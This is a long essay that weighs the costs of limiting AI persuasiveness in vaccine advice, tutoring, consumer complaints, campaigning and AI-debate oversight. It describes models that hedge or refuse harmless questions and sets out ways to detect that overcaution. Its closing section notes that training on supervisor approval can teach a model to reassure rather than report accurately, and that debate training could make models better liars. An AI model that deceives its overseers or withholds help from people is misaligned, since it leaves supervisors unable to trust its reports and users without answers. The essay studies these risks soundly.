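Suppose a mother asks a chatbot why her 12-year-old daughter, who has no interest in boys, shouldn't wait to get the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV). HPV is a sexually transmitted virus that causes most cervical cancer.

A model with no limit on persuasion might tell a mother not to delay her daughter's HPV vaccination, because the vaccine prevents infection but cannot clear an existing one. It would add that vaccination prevents about 90 per cent of the cancers HPV causes, that the common side effects are a sore arm and sometimes fainting, and that researchers have looked for harm to fertility and not found it.

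If a mother asks why her child's age matters for a vaccine, a model trained to hedge might reply that many health authorities recommend the vaccine, that some parents have concerns, that every child is different and that she should speak to a professional. All of this is true, but it doesn't answer her question.

A model trained never to take a side might list three reasons to vaccinate now and three to wait. It could include every fact that a full answer would and still mislead a reader, because two lists of equal length suggest that doctors are evenly divided.

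The full answer is the most likely to change the mother's mind, and it is also the best explanation. The hedged answer leaves out facts, and the neutral answer leaves out how strong the evidence is on each side, which she also needs to know.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues tested something close to a limit on AI persuasion by changing GPT-4's instructions for conversations with people who believed a conspiracy theory. When they told the model to persuade, confidence in the theory fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. When they told it to inform rather than persuade, confidence fell by 11.6 points, which was not detectably different. When they told it to persuade without evidence or reasoning, confidence fell by only 3.8 points, about two-thirds less than with the original instruction to persuade.

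The experiment could have missed a moderate loss, since the informing model could have been about a third less effective within the margin of error. That model still gave people counterarguments, so it was closer to the full answer to the mother than to the neutral one. The researchers did not test a model that gave both sides equal space.

GPT-4 could persuade people without relying on warmth, however. The informing model did much less to build rapport but was not detectably less effective, and stories and appeals to empathy were not clearly associated with larger changes in belief. A limit on emotional techniques alone would probably not hinder fact-checkers much.

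### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) is the best-known evidence that persuasive AI can do good. Participants talked with GPT-4 Turbo for three rounds about a conspiracy theory they believed, while a control group had a neutral chat. The model's arguments reduced belief by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2 per cent of the model's claims true, 0.8 per cent misleading and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

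In 2026 the journal *Science* attached an expression of concern to the paper because the researchers had not applied their screening rules as the paper described, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset (Phelan, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*). Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people instead of 2,190, but they still show the 20 per cent reduction and that it persisted.

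Several experiments have since found similar effects, though many of them share researchers with the original. One exception is the work of political scientist Brendan Nyhan, who told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result twice at Dartmouth College (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). In the original team's latest experiment, which used the newer GPT-5.2, belief fell by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 in a control group. Among people who initially thought their theory was more likely true than false, 23 per cent ended up thinking the opposite, compared with 1.5 per cent in the control group.

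The method also works on beliefs with obvious political consequences. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Conversations with AI reduced their confidence in those claims more than telling them they were wrong did, and the firmest believers changed the most. Adapting the arguments to people's values worked no better than adapting the information. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, reports a trial with 1,224 participants. Those who started with an unfavourable view of Jews also came to see them more warmly.

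Speed may be useful here too. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment on 789 Americans in the days after a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump in July 2024, when fact-checkers had had little time to work. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, reports that chatbots can counter such theories while they are still emerging. (The same skill can also spread them, as Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026).)

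For *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) read transcripts from the 2024 study and found that the people most invested in a theory often resisted the chatbot's arguments. Some treated it as naive, and one told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Wardle and colleagues worry that arguing with such people might strengthen their beliefs, an effect that an average across participants could hide.

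In the newer data, the model still reduced belief among people who called their theory very important to their view of the world, by 9.8 points more than the control conversation did. The corresponding figure for everyone else was 14.7 points, and the difference between the groups could be chance. Because 9.8 points is an average, some people may have become more convinced of their theory. The participants had also signed up for paid surveys, and someone devoted to a conspiracy theory may never agree to discuss it with a chatbot.

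### Chatbots compared with leaflets

Health agencies already have leaflets, so under a limit on AI they would lose only what a chatbot achieves beyond a leaflet. *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain to see no message, read their government's HPV leaflet, or talk to GPT-4o for at least three minutes. The leaflet raised parents' intention to vaccinate by 0.53 standard deviations, and the chatbot raised it by 0.48. A version of the chatbot that wrote at most three sentences at a time raised it by 0.33. After 45 days only the leaflet still had an effect, and neither the leaflet group nor the chatbot groups reported more vaccinations than the parents who saw no message.

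The trial probably overstated how well the leaflet would work in practice, because parents had to keep it on screen for three minutes and 98 per cent of those who answered said they had read it carefully. In a waiting room, many would put it down. But parents may also give up on a chatbot. About 11 per cent of the parents assigned to one started that part of the study but did not finish it, compared with 3 per cent of those assigned to the leaflet.

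A larger trial had a similar result. *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent* reports on 7,368 Americans who were unsure about the vaccine or against it. GPT-4 Turbo raised their intention to vaccinate a son by 9.7 points and a daughter by 7.7, while an official brochure raised it by 8.0 and 5.5. These differences could be due to chance, although GPT-4 Turbo was more likely to produce changes of over 30 points. Another AI model checked all 15,559 claims GPT-4 Turbo made and judged 0.4 per cent to be medically inaccurate. Both trials used models much older than today's, so a current model might do better than a brochure.

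In a trial that measured behaviour, a chatbot did much better, but the comparison was easier. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, studied 2,671 parents of schoolgirls in Shanghai and Anhui. Parents in half of the school classes got access to a chatbot that combined GPT-4 with a database of information from Chinese health authorities. Within two weeks, 7.1 per cent of parents with the chatbot had booked a vaccination or had their daughter vaccinated, compared with 1.8 per cent of parents who received the usual local health promotion. Most of these were bookings. Only 17 girls in the chatbot group and one in the other group had been vaccinated.

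Parents in the chatbot group also got a reminder every four days, which may have had its own effect. They were no more willing to vaccinate or confident in the vaccine than parents in the control group. Many of their questions were about safety, but others were about eligibility, price and where to get an appointment. The chatbot may have helped mainly by telling already willing parents what to do next, and a limit on persuasion need not interfere with that.

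The evidence on the environment is thinner. Lu (2026) found that people became modestly more supportive of climate action and flu vaccination after talking with ChatGPT, but the study compared their answers with their own earlier ones, so some of the change may have had other causes. *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026) reports that, among people who used ChatGPT to check claims about the climate, those who already accepted the scientific consensus found it more credible. If that pattern is general, chatbots will have the most trouble persuading the people who are most mistaken.

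The brochure trial allows a rough estimate of the loss from a limit. If the chatbot refuses to discuss the vaccine and a share *q* of parents read the brochure instead, the average loss in intention to vaccinate a son is 9.7 − 8.0*q* points. The table also uses two results from the conspiracy experiments, on the assumption that they apply to vaccines.

| What happens under the limit | Average loss in intention to vaccinate a son |
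|---|---|
| The chatbot informs parents without trying to persuade them | About 0 points, possibly up to 3.3 |
| The chatbot refuses, and every parent reads the brochure | 1.7 points |
| The chatbot refuses, and half of the parents read the brochure | 5.7 points |
| The chatbot argues for the vaccine without using evidence | 6.3 points |
| The chatbot refuses, and no parent reads the brochure | 9.7 points |

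The loss therefore depends mostly on how the developer builds the limit and on what parents do when the chatbot doesn't help them. These figures measure intentions immediately after the conversation. The effect on actual vaccinations could be far smaller, given that Sehgal's team found none.

### What a tutor needs persuasion for

Much of a tutor's work, such as presenting facts and setting and marking exercises, doesn't require changing a student's mind. In Kestin, Miller and colleagues' *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), 194 Harvard physics students learned one lesson in class and another at home from an AI tutor. They learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and in less time. The tutor guided them step by step through material their teachers had prepared, so it probably succeeded more because of good explanations and a suitable pace than because of persuasion.

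Other parts of teaching do involve persuasion. A student may be sure that a heavy ball falls faster than a light one, and stating the correct rule often won't change her mind. The tutor has to find out why she believes it and show her where her reasoning fails, which is much the same task as talking somebody out of a conspiracy theory. A model trained never to contradict its users would be useless for this. Physics mistakes should usually be easier to correct, though, because few people's worldviews depend on them.

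A tutor must also get students to do work they would rather avoid. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) had almost a thousand Turkish secondary school students practise mathematics with one of two versions of GPT-4 or with no AI. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice than those without AI, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam taken without AI, apparently because they had used the chatbot to get answers. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. A tutor can be designed to withhold answers without any persuasive skill, but it might need that skill to keep a frustrated 15-year-old working on the problem.

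Facts may not be the best way to motivate people. In the petition experiments, helping people plan when and how to act worked better than giving them information. A limit that allowed facts but discouraged this kind of prompting would therefore hurt a tutor's ability to motivate more than its ability to explain. Neither of these tutoring trials separated motivation from explanation, so we can only guess how much of the benefit depends on persuasion.

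A chatbot can also teach people things without noticeably changing their opinions. Parents who used the Chinese vaccine chatbot improved their scores on questions about HPV and its vaccine from 3.9 to 4.3 out of 6, while parents without it hardly improved. Yet the chatbot users' willingness and confidence changed no more than the control group's, though about three-quarters had been willing at the start, which left less room for change.

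### When an explanation makes decisions worse

A persuasive explanation is only useful if its conclusion is right. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people judged from a short table of facts whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right about 70 per cent of the time. Some also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

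None of the explanations made people's decisions noticeably more accurate. People followed the model more often when it gave a neutral explanation, but much of the increase was in cases where the model was wrong. Extremely persuasive explanations slowed people down without making them follow the model much more, perhaps because the exaggerated language put them off. About 23 per cent of the people who read persuasive explanations did better than the model, compared with about 31 per cent of the others, but this difference could be due to chance.

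Trusting a model more does not necessarily make people more accurate. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and an explanation convinces people to follow the model in 10 cases where they would otherwise have overruled it. Their accuracy rises if the model was right in more than five of those cases and falls if it was right in fewer. A model that is right 70 per cent of the time overall may be right in only half of them, because people tend to overrule it when its answer looks wrong.

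Limiting persuasive style would not have eliminated misplaced trust, since the neutral explanations increased it too. The explanations added few facts, because people could already see the table. In the vaccine trials, by contrast, the model told parents things they probably didn't know, and its medical claims were almost always accurate. So the danger is greatest when a model argues for an uncertain guess to someone who cannot check it.

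A friendly manner can have a similar effect. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes work at Penn State in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when it was badly wrong. The researchers think tools for checking its answers could restore some scepticism. Such tools would protect users from wrong answers without taking away good explanations.

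### Whether public bodies should persuade at all

Some people believe a public body should inform citizens and leave the decision to them, so they would not count the disappearance of persuasive health chatbots as a loss. *Five rules for evidence communication* (2020), by David Spiegelhalter and colleagues, takes this position in its first rule, which is to inform and not persuade. An agency that presses people towards a choice may be tempted to leave out inconvenient facts, and if its advice later proves wrong, people may stop believing it on other subjects. A chatbot that argues patiently with millions of citizens on a government's behalf would make both problems worse.

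The objection is strongest for choices that depend on what a patient values. A prostate cancer test may find a dangerous tumour early, but it may also lead to treatment, with lasting side effects, for a tumour that would never have caused trouble. Men may reasonably choose differently, so an agency's chatbot should describe both outcomes without pushing them to take or refuse the test.

Informing and persuading are harder to separate for a question like the mother's. An agency that tells her how well the vaccine works and why the age matters will probably persuade her, even if it doesn't intend to. To avoid that, it would have to withhold relevant facts or pretend the evidence was balanced, and either would leave her less well informed. The conspiracy experiments suggest that an agency can follow Spiegelhalter's rule and still change minds, because the model instructed to inform did about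 as well as the one instructed to persuade.

An agency that wants to persuade people can tell them so. When Costello's team warned participants that the AI would try to change their minds, belief fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 without the warning, a difference that could easily be chance. In any case, the objection supports rules about how public bodies instruct their chatbots, but gives a developer no reason to make the model worse at explaining for everyone.

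### Detecting excessive caution

A developer who adds a limit should test whether it has made the model too cautious to be useful. The simplest test is to ask the model harmless questions with and without the limit and compare how often it refuses. Questions from real users are better than invented ones because they include the awkward phrasing and partly false assumptions that are likely to trigger a refusal. The parents in the Chinese trial, for example, asked their chatbot 16,950 questions, nearly a quarter of them about safety and side effects.

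Counting refusals would catch a model that declined to answer the mother but not one that hedged. Doctors could therefore read the answers without knowing which model wrote them, and mark whether each one contained the facts the person needed and gave a clear recommendation where the evidence supports one. To use invented figures, if the share of complete answers fell from 90 to 70 per cent while refusals stayed at 1 per cent, the limit would be making answers worse without raising the refusal rate.

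The same problem affects tests of accuracy. Checking each claim rewards a model that hedges, since one that says little makes few mistakes. Testing the users is more informative. A developer could randomly assign people to the model with or without the limit, then give them a short quiz like the one in the Chinese trial, which asked parents to judge six statements of knowledge and four rumours. Students could take an exam without the model, as they did in Turkey. A limit that lowered these scores would have made the model a worse teacher, even if everything the model said was true.

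Finally, the developer should find out where people go when the model does not help them. Vaccines Today's *Vaccine information* reports that chatbots may give more accurate information about vaccines than search engines do, so a parent who gives up on a cautious chatbot and searches the web could end up worse informed. But she might also ring her doctor. In the Chinese trial, 49 per cent of parents with the chatbot consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 18 per cent of the others, which suggests that a helpful chatbot can send people to a doctor as well as replace one. The developer could survey people two weeks after the conversation about what they read, whom they consulted and what they decided. Usage records would not be enough, because they don't show whether someone left for an anti-vaccine forum or a clinic.

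## Estimating what honest advocates would lose

An advocate wants something from the reader, such as a refund, a donation or a vote, whereas teachers and nurses mostly want people to understand something. Suppose a bank charges a woman twice for the same transfer and refuses to refund her. If chatbots stopped writing arguments, the bank would lose little, because it employs people to write its letters. The woman would have to write her own letter, pay somebody to do it, or give up.

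Her loss therefore depends on who would write the argument instead. When AI competed with human persuaders, its lead over random laypeople was twice its lead over coached champion debaters, so people who argue badly probably have the most to lose. Organisations with paid writers also use AI, but they lose least because they could go back to those writers. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* that AI had written or substantially changed up to 24 per cent of the text in corporate press releases by 2024.

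### Complaints to financial firms

The best evidence of a benefit comes from *The adoption and efficacy of large language models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2026), which analyses 1,134,512 complaints that Americans sent to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, between 2015 and March 2024. By the end of that period, 9.8 per cent of new complaints were almost certainly written with AI's help, according to an AI detector. After ChatGPT's release, firms offered relief, monetary or otherwise, in response to 49.3 per cent of the complaints in this group and 39.9 per cent of those probably written without AI.

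People who use AI may differ from people who don't, so Shin and colleagues looked for something that affects AI use but not a firm's decision. They used two characteristics of each customer's postal area that predicted AI use, namely how many households had internet access and how many residents spoke a language other than English at home. They estimated that AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9), after using these characteristics to correct for hidden differences between customers and adjusting for the subject of each complaint. The method fails if internet access or language affects relief in some other way. The two characteristics did not predict relief in complaints from before ChatGPT, which is reassuring, though something else could have changed in those areas afterwards.

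The researchers also ran three experiments in which 1,010 people acted as complaint handlers. They read real complaints, some of which ChatGPT had edited without changing the facts, and rated how likely they would be to offer compensation. The edited versions scored about 0.3 points higher on a seven-point scale in the first two experiments, and 0.17 points higher in the third, where both versions were the same length.

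ChatGPT had instructions to make these complaints clearer, more coherent or more professional, but no instructions to argue harder. A rule against inventing evidence or pressing people emotionally would still allow this help. Training a model to be unpersuasive might remove it, because clear writing is persuasive.

Shin and colleagues call AI an equaliser because the customers who used it would otherwise have been less likely to get relief. This shows that disadvantaged people used AI, but not that they gained more from it than others did. Liang and colleagues, who examined 687,241 complaints to the same agency, also found more AI use in areas with fewer graduates. They estimated that AI accounted for 19.9 per cent of the text from those areas, compared with 17.4 per cent elsewhere. The share was 18.2 per cent in highly urban areas and 10.9 per cent in other areas. These figures describe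 places rather than individuals, and they don't measure whether people benefited.

The use of AI for complaints initially grew fastest where more residents spoke another language at home, so people writing in a second language seem to have been among the first to use it. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service (2026), which settles disputes between customers and financial firms for free, told regulators that AI can help people overcome language barriers and organise their complaints. Its chief operating officer, Harris (2026), writes in *Embracing AI’s transformational impact on consumer complaints* that AI can also make a significant difference for some people with neurodevelopmental conditions. Both describe what staff have seen and do not measure whether these customers win more often.

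Legal language can be a barrier even for people writing in their first language. *Grahak-Nyay* (2025) describes a chatbot that helps people in India prepare consumer complaints, and reports that the country's National Consumer Helpline registered about 108,000 complaints a month in 2023–24. People filing complaints do not need a lawyer, but many struggle with the legal terms, the deadlines and where to file. The chatbot runs on an open-source model, so a limit on ChatGPT would not affect it.

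### People who go to court without a lawyer

The evidence from American courts is less encouraging. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined about 2.8 million federal civil cases filed between 2008 and 2025. The share of plaintiffs who represented themselves rose from 11.3 per cent before ChatGPT's release to 16.9 per cent after it. The average number of people suing without a lawyer each quarter rose from 4,152 to 6,423.

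To see whether AI contributed to this, Cohen-Sasson scored 12,842 complaints for three signs of AI writing: sentences of similar length, words that AI overuses, and a varied vocabulary. Some human writing has all three, so the useful figure is the increase since ChatGPT's release, which was 13.9 per cent of the complaints drafted freely rather than on a court's form.

These complaints looked more professional, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per thousand words compared with 4.4 in the others. But courts dismissed 61.1 per cent of them, compared with 53.6 per cent of the others. Only 47 of the flagged cases ended in a clear judgment for one side, and the plaintiff won about three of those. That is too few judgments to tell whether AI affected the chance of winning.

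AI may have ruined good cases, or it may have encouraged people with weak cases to sue when they otherwise would not have. Either could explain the higher dismissal rate, and the study cannot separate the two. If the share of plaintiffs who win stays the same while more people sue, more people win in total. Cohen-Sasson also argues that being heard has value even for those who lose. However, hopeless lawsuits burden the people who have to answer them.

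The growth does not seem to come mainly from the poorest plaintiffs. Among people who sued without a lawyer, the share whose court fees were waived because they could not afford them fell from 42.3 to 35.9 per cent.

AI may help more with complaints to firms than with lawsuits. A complaint handler with some discretion may be more generous to a customer whose story is easy to follow, but a judge has to dismiss even a well-written claim if the law gives the plaintiff no remedy.

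### Patients, charities and public comments

A patient whose insurer refuses to pay for treatment is in much the same position as the bank's customer. Shin and colleagues mention such appeals as another situation where writing well matters, but their data cover only financial firms. The 6.9-point gain might be smaller for patients, because an insurer's doctor may care more about the medical records than the prose, or larger, because AI can find a clinical guideline the patient didn't know about. Losing an appeal can also cost far more than a bank charge.

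For small charities, the most relevant evidence is the low-stakes experiment in which Claude raised more for Save the Children than professional fundraisers did. A charity with two employees has no professional fundraisers, so it would lose more from a limit on AI persuasion than Save the Children would. But an unknown charity may find it harder to win donors' trust.

Small groups can also use AI to comment on proposed regulations. American agencies must consider the comments they receive but do not always act on them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) cites an analysis of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, which found that agencies made no change to the binding text in about two-thirds of the places where they cited a public comment. If limits on AI persuasion prevent a tenants' group from producing a well-argued comment, the group loses a chance to influence the rule,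 but often the comment would not have changed it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic forbid

Some honest advocates already face limits. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its safety framework but kept its ban on using its models for political campaigning and lobbying. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as producing or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Users may not create campaign emails, texts or social media posts of this kind, choose which voters should receive which message, or run a chatbot that talks to the public. Tailored messages are banned even if a person checks each one before it goes out. The rules apply to everyone, including volunteers with no official role.

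A local candidate can still ask ChatGPT to summarise the council's budget, plan her events, suggest slogans and draft a speech, as long as a person delivers it. But she would have to write her own email to supporters. It is unclear whether ChatGPT could write a leaflet for her to send to 400 houses, because OpenAI does not say how many recipients make a message "scaled". Ace Parsi, the West Virginia candidate whose team used chatbots to text voters, could not use ChatGPT for that under these rules.

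A 2024 Anthropic policy banned users from advocating any candidate, party, issue or position, and from lobbying officials. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) announced that narrower rules would replace the ban, after users told the company that it also hindered policy research, civic education and political writing.

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. It targets deception by prohibiting users from inventing supporters, hiding who is paying for a message, spreading false information about a candidate or a policy, or sending officials mass automated messages that conceal that AI produced them. A small charity that wants its MP to support a bill can comply by checking its facts and signing its own name. When Anthropic tested its models before the 2026 elections, it counted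 requests for campaign content as legitimate. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 prompts, half of them legitimate and half harmful.

The policy is more demanding when someone prepares legal documents for another person to sign or file. A qualified person must review them first, and the client must know that AI helped. An advice centre with a solicitor can meet these requirements, but one run entirely by volunteers may not be able to. Insurers must also have a qualified person review a refusal of care that Claude recommends, but they may approve doctor-ordered care without that review.

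Honest campaigners would therefore lose more under OpenAI's rules than under Anthropic's. OpenAI's rules restrict a truthful email because of its purpose and scale, while Anthropic's would mostly stop advocates who mislead people. OpenAI says it wants to give society more time to adapt, and a rule about scale may be easier to enforce than one about truth. Campaigners barred from using ChatGPT for an email can still write it with Claude, so they lose less from OpenAI's rule than they would from a ban by every developer.

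### When both sides use AI

The main objection to counting any of this as a loss is that advocacy is often a contest. If both sides argue twice as well, neither is better off, and the reader has more to read. In that case, both sides would lose nothing from a limit that applied to them equally.

A planning dispute comes closest to this. Suppose some residents oppose a developer's plan for new houses, and let *A* and *B* stand for how strongly the residents and the developer argue, respectively. In a simple model of such contests, the residents' chance of winning is *A* / (*A* + *B*). In the table, the developer starts with four times the residents' strength because it has planning consultants. All the figures are invented.

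| Who uses AI | Residents' strength | Developer's strength | Residents' chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Both sides, and it doubles each side's strength | 2 | 8 | 20% |
| Both sides, and it helps the residents more | 2 | 4.4 | 31% |
| Only the developer | 1 | 4.4 | 19% |

The objection holds if AI improves both sides' arguments by the same proportion. If AI helps amateurs more than consultants, as the contest with the debaters suggests, a limit on everyone would take the residents from 31 per cent back to 20 per cent. The residents would do worst if the developer switched to an open-weight model and they did not.

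A better objection doesn't mean the residents ought to win. The people who would live in the new houses may not know about the dispute, and AI doesn't help them if they never write to the planning officer. Society gains from a better objection mainly when the officer learns something from it, for instance that the access road floods every winter.

Charities compete with each other for only some of the money they raise. In the Save the Children experiment, participants gave money that they would otherwise have kept, so no other charity lost out directly. But regular donors may have a fixed amount in mind for the year, so a gift to one charity would leave less for others. If £60 of every extra £100 that a small charity raised with AI would have gone to other charities, a limit would cost that charity £100 but charities as a whole only £40.

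The objection is weakest for the complaint to the bank. The customer competes with the bank, which already has trained staff, and her refund usually costs other customers very little. The dispute also has a right answer, since the bank either charged her twice or did not. Helping her clearly explain what happened makes a correct decision more likely, even if the bank also uses AI to write its reply.

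But AI may become less useful to her as more people use it. If firms treat good writing as a sign of a serious complaint, good writing will stop being a sign once every complaint is well written. When Shin's data end, AI had clearly helped with fewer than one in ten complaints, so the 6.9-point gain may have shrunk since then. Shin and colleagues suggest that regulators check whether firms treat complaints with the same facts the same way. If firms did, customers would gain nothing from polish and lose little if a limit took it away.

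### The cost to officials

Somebody has to read all these arguments. Objecting to a planning application used to take time and often specialist knowledge (Сизов, 2026, *Державні органи Великої Британії борються з шквалом скарг, згенерованих чат-ботами*, a Ukrainian version of a Guardian report). This effort discouraged some people with good objections, but it also spared officials many trivial ones.

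According to 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same report, an association of local-government lawyers said most complaints were now ten times as long as before, and the longest it knew of ran to about 200 pages. The summary also cites a caseworker for one MP, who thought about half of the emails her office received involved AI. Thomas (2026), in *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload*, reports that Newport City Council in Wales said its "wave" of AI-assisted comments and complaints was still growing.

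These are mostly the impressions of people who feel overworked, and the counts are less dramatic. London's transport authority received 4,769 freedom of information requests in 2025–26, only 5 per cent above the previous record. The Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) received 53,600 complaints between April and June 2026, down from 68,000 a year earlier, when many cases concerned car loans. Complaints to its Australian counterpart rose by 23 per cent in early 2026, Capital Brief reported, although the rise may have had causes other than AI.

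The ombudsman's difficulty is the time each case takes. The Financial Ombudsman Service estimated from a small sample that AI had probably contributed to 35 per cent of replies to its initial assessments. Some of these replies were clearer as a result, but others cited laws and past decisions that don't exist, which caseworkers had to check. In March 2026 Harris described long AI-written complaints as an emerging risk for financial firms but not yet a major operational problem.

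Suppose an AI-assisted complaint takes an extra 30 minutes to handle and a caseworker's time costs £25 an hour (both figures are invented). A hundred such complaints would cost an extra £1,250 to handle. If Shin's estimate applied, about seven more customers would get relief, at a cost of roughly £180 each. That would be worthwhile for a customer owed £1,000, but not for one owed £20 or nothing.

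Making models less persuasive would not necessarily save officials time, because a model that argues badly can still write 200 pages. Some British public bodies have instead introduced word limits or standard forms for complaints, and Wiltshire Council is considering using AI to summarise long emails. *AI tools aimed at modernising planning unveiled* (Eichler, 2026) reported that the government has also given English planning officials AI tools to process applications faster. American regulators once received 700,000 comments on a single air quality rule, and *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes using AI to group such comments by issue. Officials could then count copies of a form letter as a sign of public feeling without treating each one as new evidence.

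Paid representatives may need a different remedy. Some claims firms take up to 30 per cent of a customer's compensation, and a few have sent the ombudsman about 200 pages in reply to a six-to-eight-page decision. Since 2025, claims firms have had to pay £250 for each case after their first ten in a year. The ombudsman says their complaints now come with better evidence, according to Credit Connect's *FOS complaints hit a two year low following overhaul of rules* (2026). More customers are also bringing their own cases. If a limit on AI sent them back to a claims firm, someone who won £1,000 could lose £300 in fees.

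### Freedom of speech

Some people would object to a limit even if advocates lost nothing measurable. They think citizens should be free to choose how they argue and with which tools, and that readers should be free to hear the best case for a view and judge it for themselves. The American constitution protects speech from the government but not from private companies, so OpenAI may refuse to write campaign emails. A law that made every developer refuse would be much harder to justify, particularly if it covered truthful messages that a person had approved and signed.

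An official who receives a thousand letters may also want to know whether they came from a thousand people who care or from one person using a chatbot. The ombudsman says it understands a customer's experience best in the customer's own voice, which AI can obscure. These are good reasons to forbid invented supporters and to ask writers to be brief, but weaker reasons to stop a real person with a real grievance from using AI to write about it, especially if that person would otherwise write nothing.

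OpenAI's rule would also restrict campaigners for AI safety. A volunteer group that supported a ballot measure to regulate AI companies could not use ChatGPT to write its mass emails, while a company that opposed the measure could pay an agency to write its emails. The rule applies to both sides, but the volunteers would lose more. It also lets OpenAI, which has an interest in the result, decide what help its critics can get from ChatGPT. That is a reason to prefer limits on deception to limits on political advocacy.

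## Estimating what the checking of AI by debate would lose

A planning officer who reads two competing letters about whether an access road floods can drive out in January and look. People who supervise advanced AI systems will often be unable to check claims this directly. An engineer who asks an AI system whether a 50,000-line program is safe to install cannot read all of it herself. If the developer trains the system on her approval, it may learn to reassure her instead of reporting accurately.

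Researchers call the problem of supervising systems that know more than their supervisors "scalable oversight". One proposed solution is to have two AI systems debate before a less knowledgeable judge. The honest system has to convince that judge, so a limit that made every model less persuasive might also make debate less reliable.

### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the method while they worked at OpenAI. In its simplest form it has five steps:

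1. Two AI systems, usually copies of the same model, receive the same question.
2. Each states its answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, and each can attack what the other has said.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser by the same amount.

Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are up to 1,000, and the judge has no time to test them all. Bob gives the correct answer, 168, and Alice says 169. Alice has to say how many of her primes fall in each half of the range, and she says 95 up to 500 and 74 above it. Bob knows the upper half has only 73, so he disputes that figure, and Alice has to split the upper half in the same way. She could give the true count for each part, but then her figures would not add up to 74.

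Each round halves the disputed range, so after about ten rounds Alice and Bob are arguing about a single number, 871. Alice says it is prime, but Bob says it is 13 times 67. The judge multiplies the two and declares Bob the winner. The judge only has to add up Alice's figures and check one product. With a billion numbers instead of a thousand, the debate would take about 30 rounds.

Ordinary arguments can narrow in a similar way. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. Neither mentions the beaches, because each picks the point most likely to settle the matter.

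### Whether lies are harder to defend

The proposal depends on the claim that in such a contest "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If Alice lies, she has to keep her whole story consistent, while Bob needs to find only one flaw. If the claim is true, honest answers win more often and training to win makes models more honest, but if it is false, the same training makes them better liars. Irving and colleagues left the claim to be tested in experiments, and acknowledged that training a superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous.

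They supported the proposal with an argument from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much work they take. Replace the human judge with a program, *H*, that can only do quick calculations. Working alone, *H* can solve the problems in a class called P. If someone shows it a solution to check, it can handle a larger class, NP. A completed sudoku, for example, is much quicker to check than to solve. In a debate about a question *q*, Alice wins if:

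there is a statement *x*₁ such that, for every reply *x*₂, there is a statement *x*₃ such that … *H*(*q*, *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, …) = yes

With enough rounds, this pattern covers every problem in PSPACE, a class believed to be far larger than NP. PSPACE includes working out who would win a board game of limited length if both sides played perfectly. A novice who could not work that out could still watch two perfect players and count the score at the end.

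The proof assumes perfect debaters, a judge who makes no mistakes, and unrealistic computing power for the honest debater. The 2018 paper offers it only as an analogy. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents versions of debate in which the honest side can win with a manageable amount of computation, even against a dishonest side that uses vastly more.

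The first experiment used images of handwritten digits. Two programs argued about which digit an image showed by revealing one pixel at a time to a weak image classifier. The classifier was right 59.4 per cent of the time when it saw six random pixels. When the programs chose the pixels, it was right 88.9 per cent of the time if the program arguing for the wrong digit had to name that digit in advance, and 74.4 per cent if it did not. Neither program could fake a pixel, and real debates rarely have evidence that reliable.

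### Persuasive debaters and accurate judges

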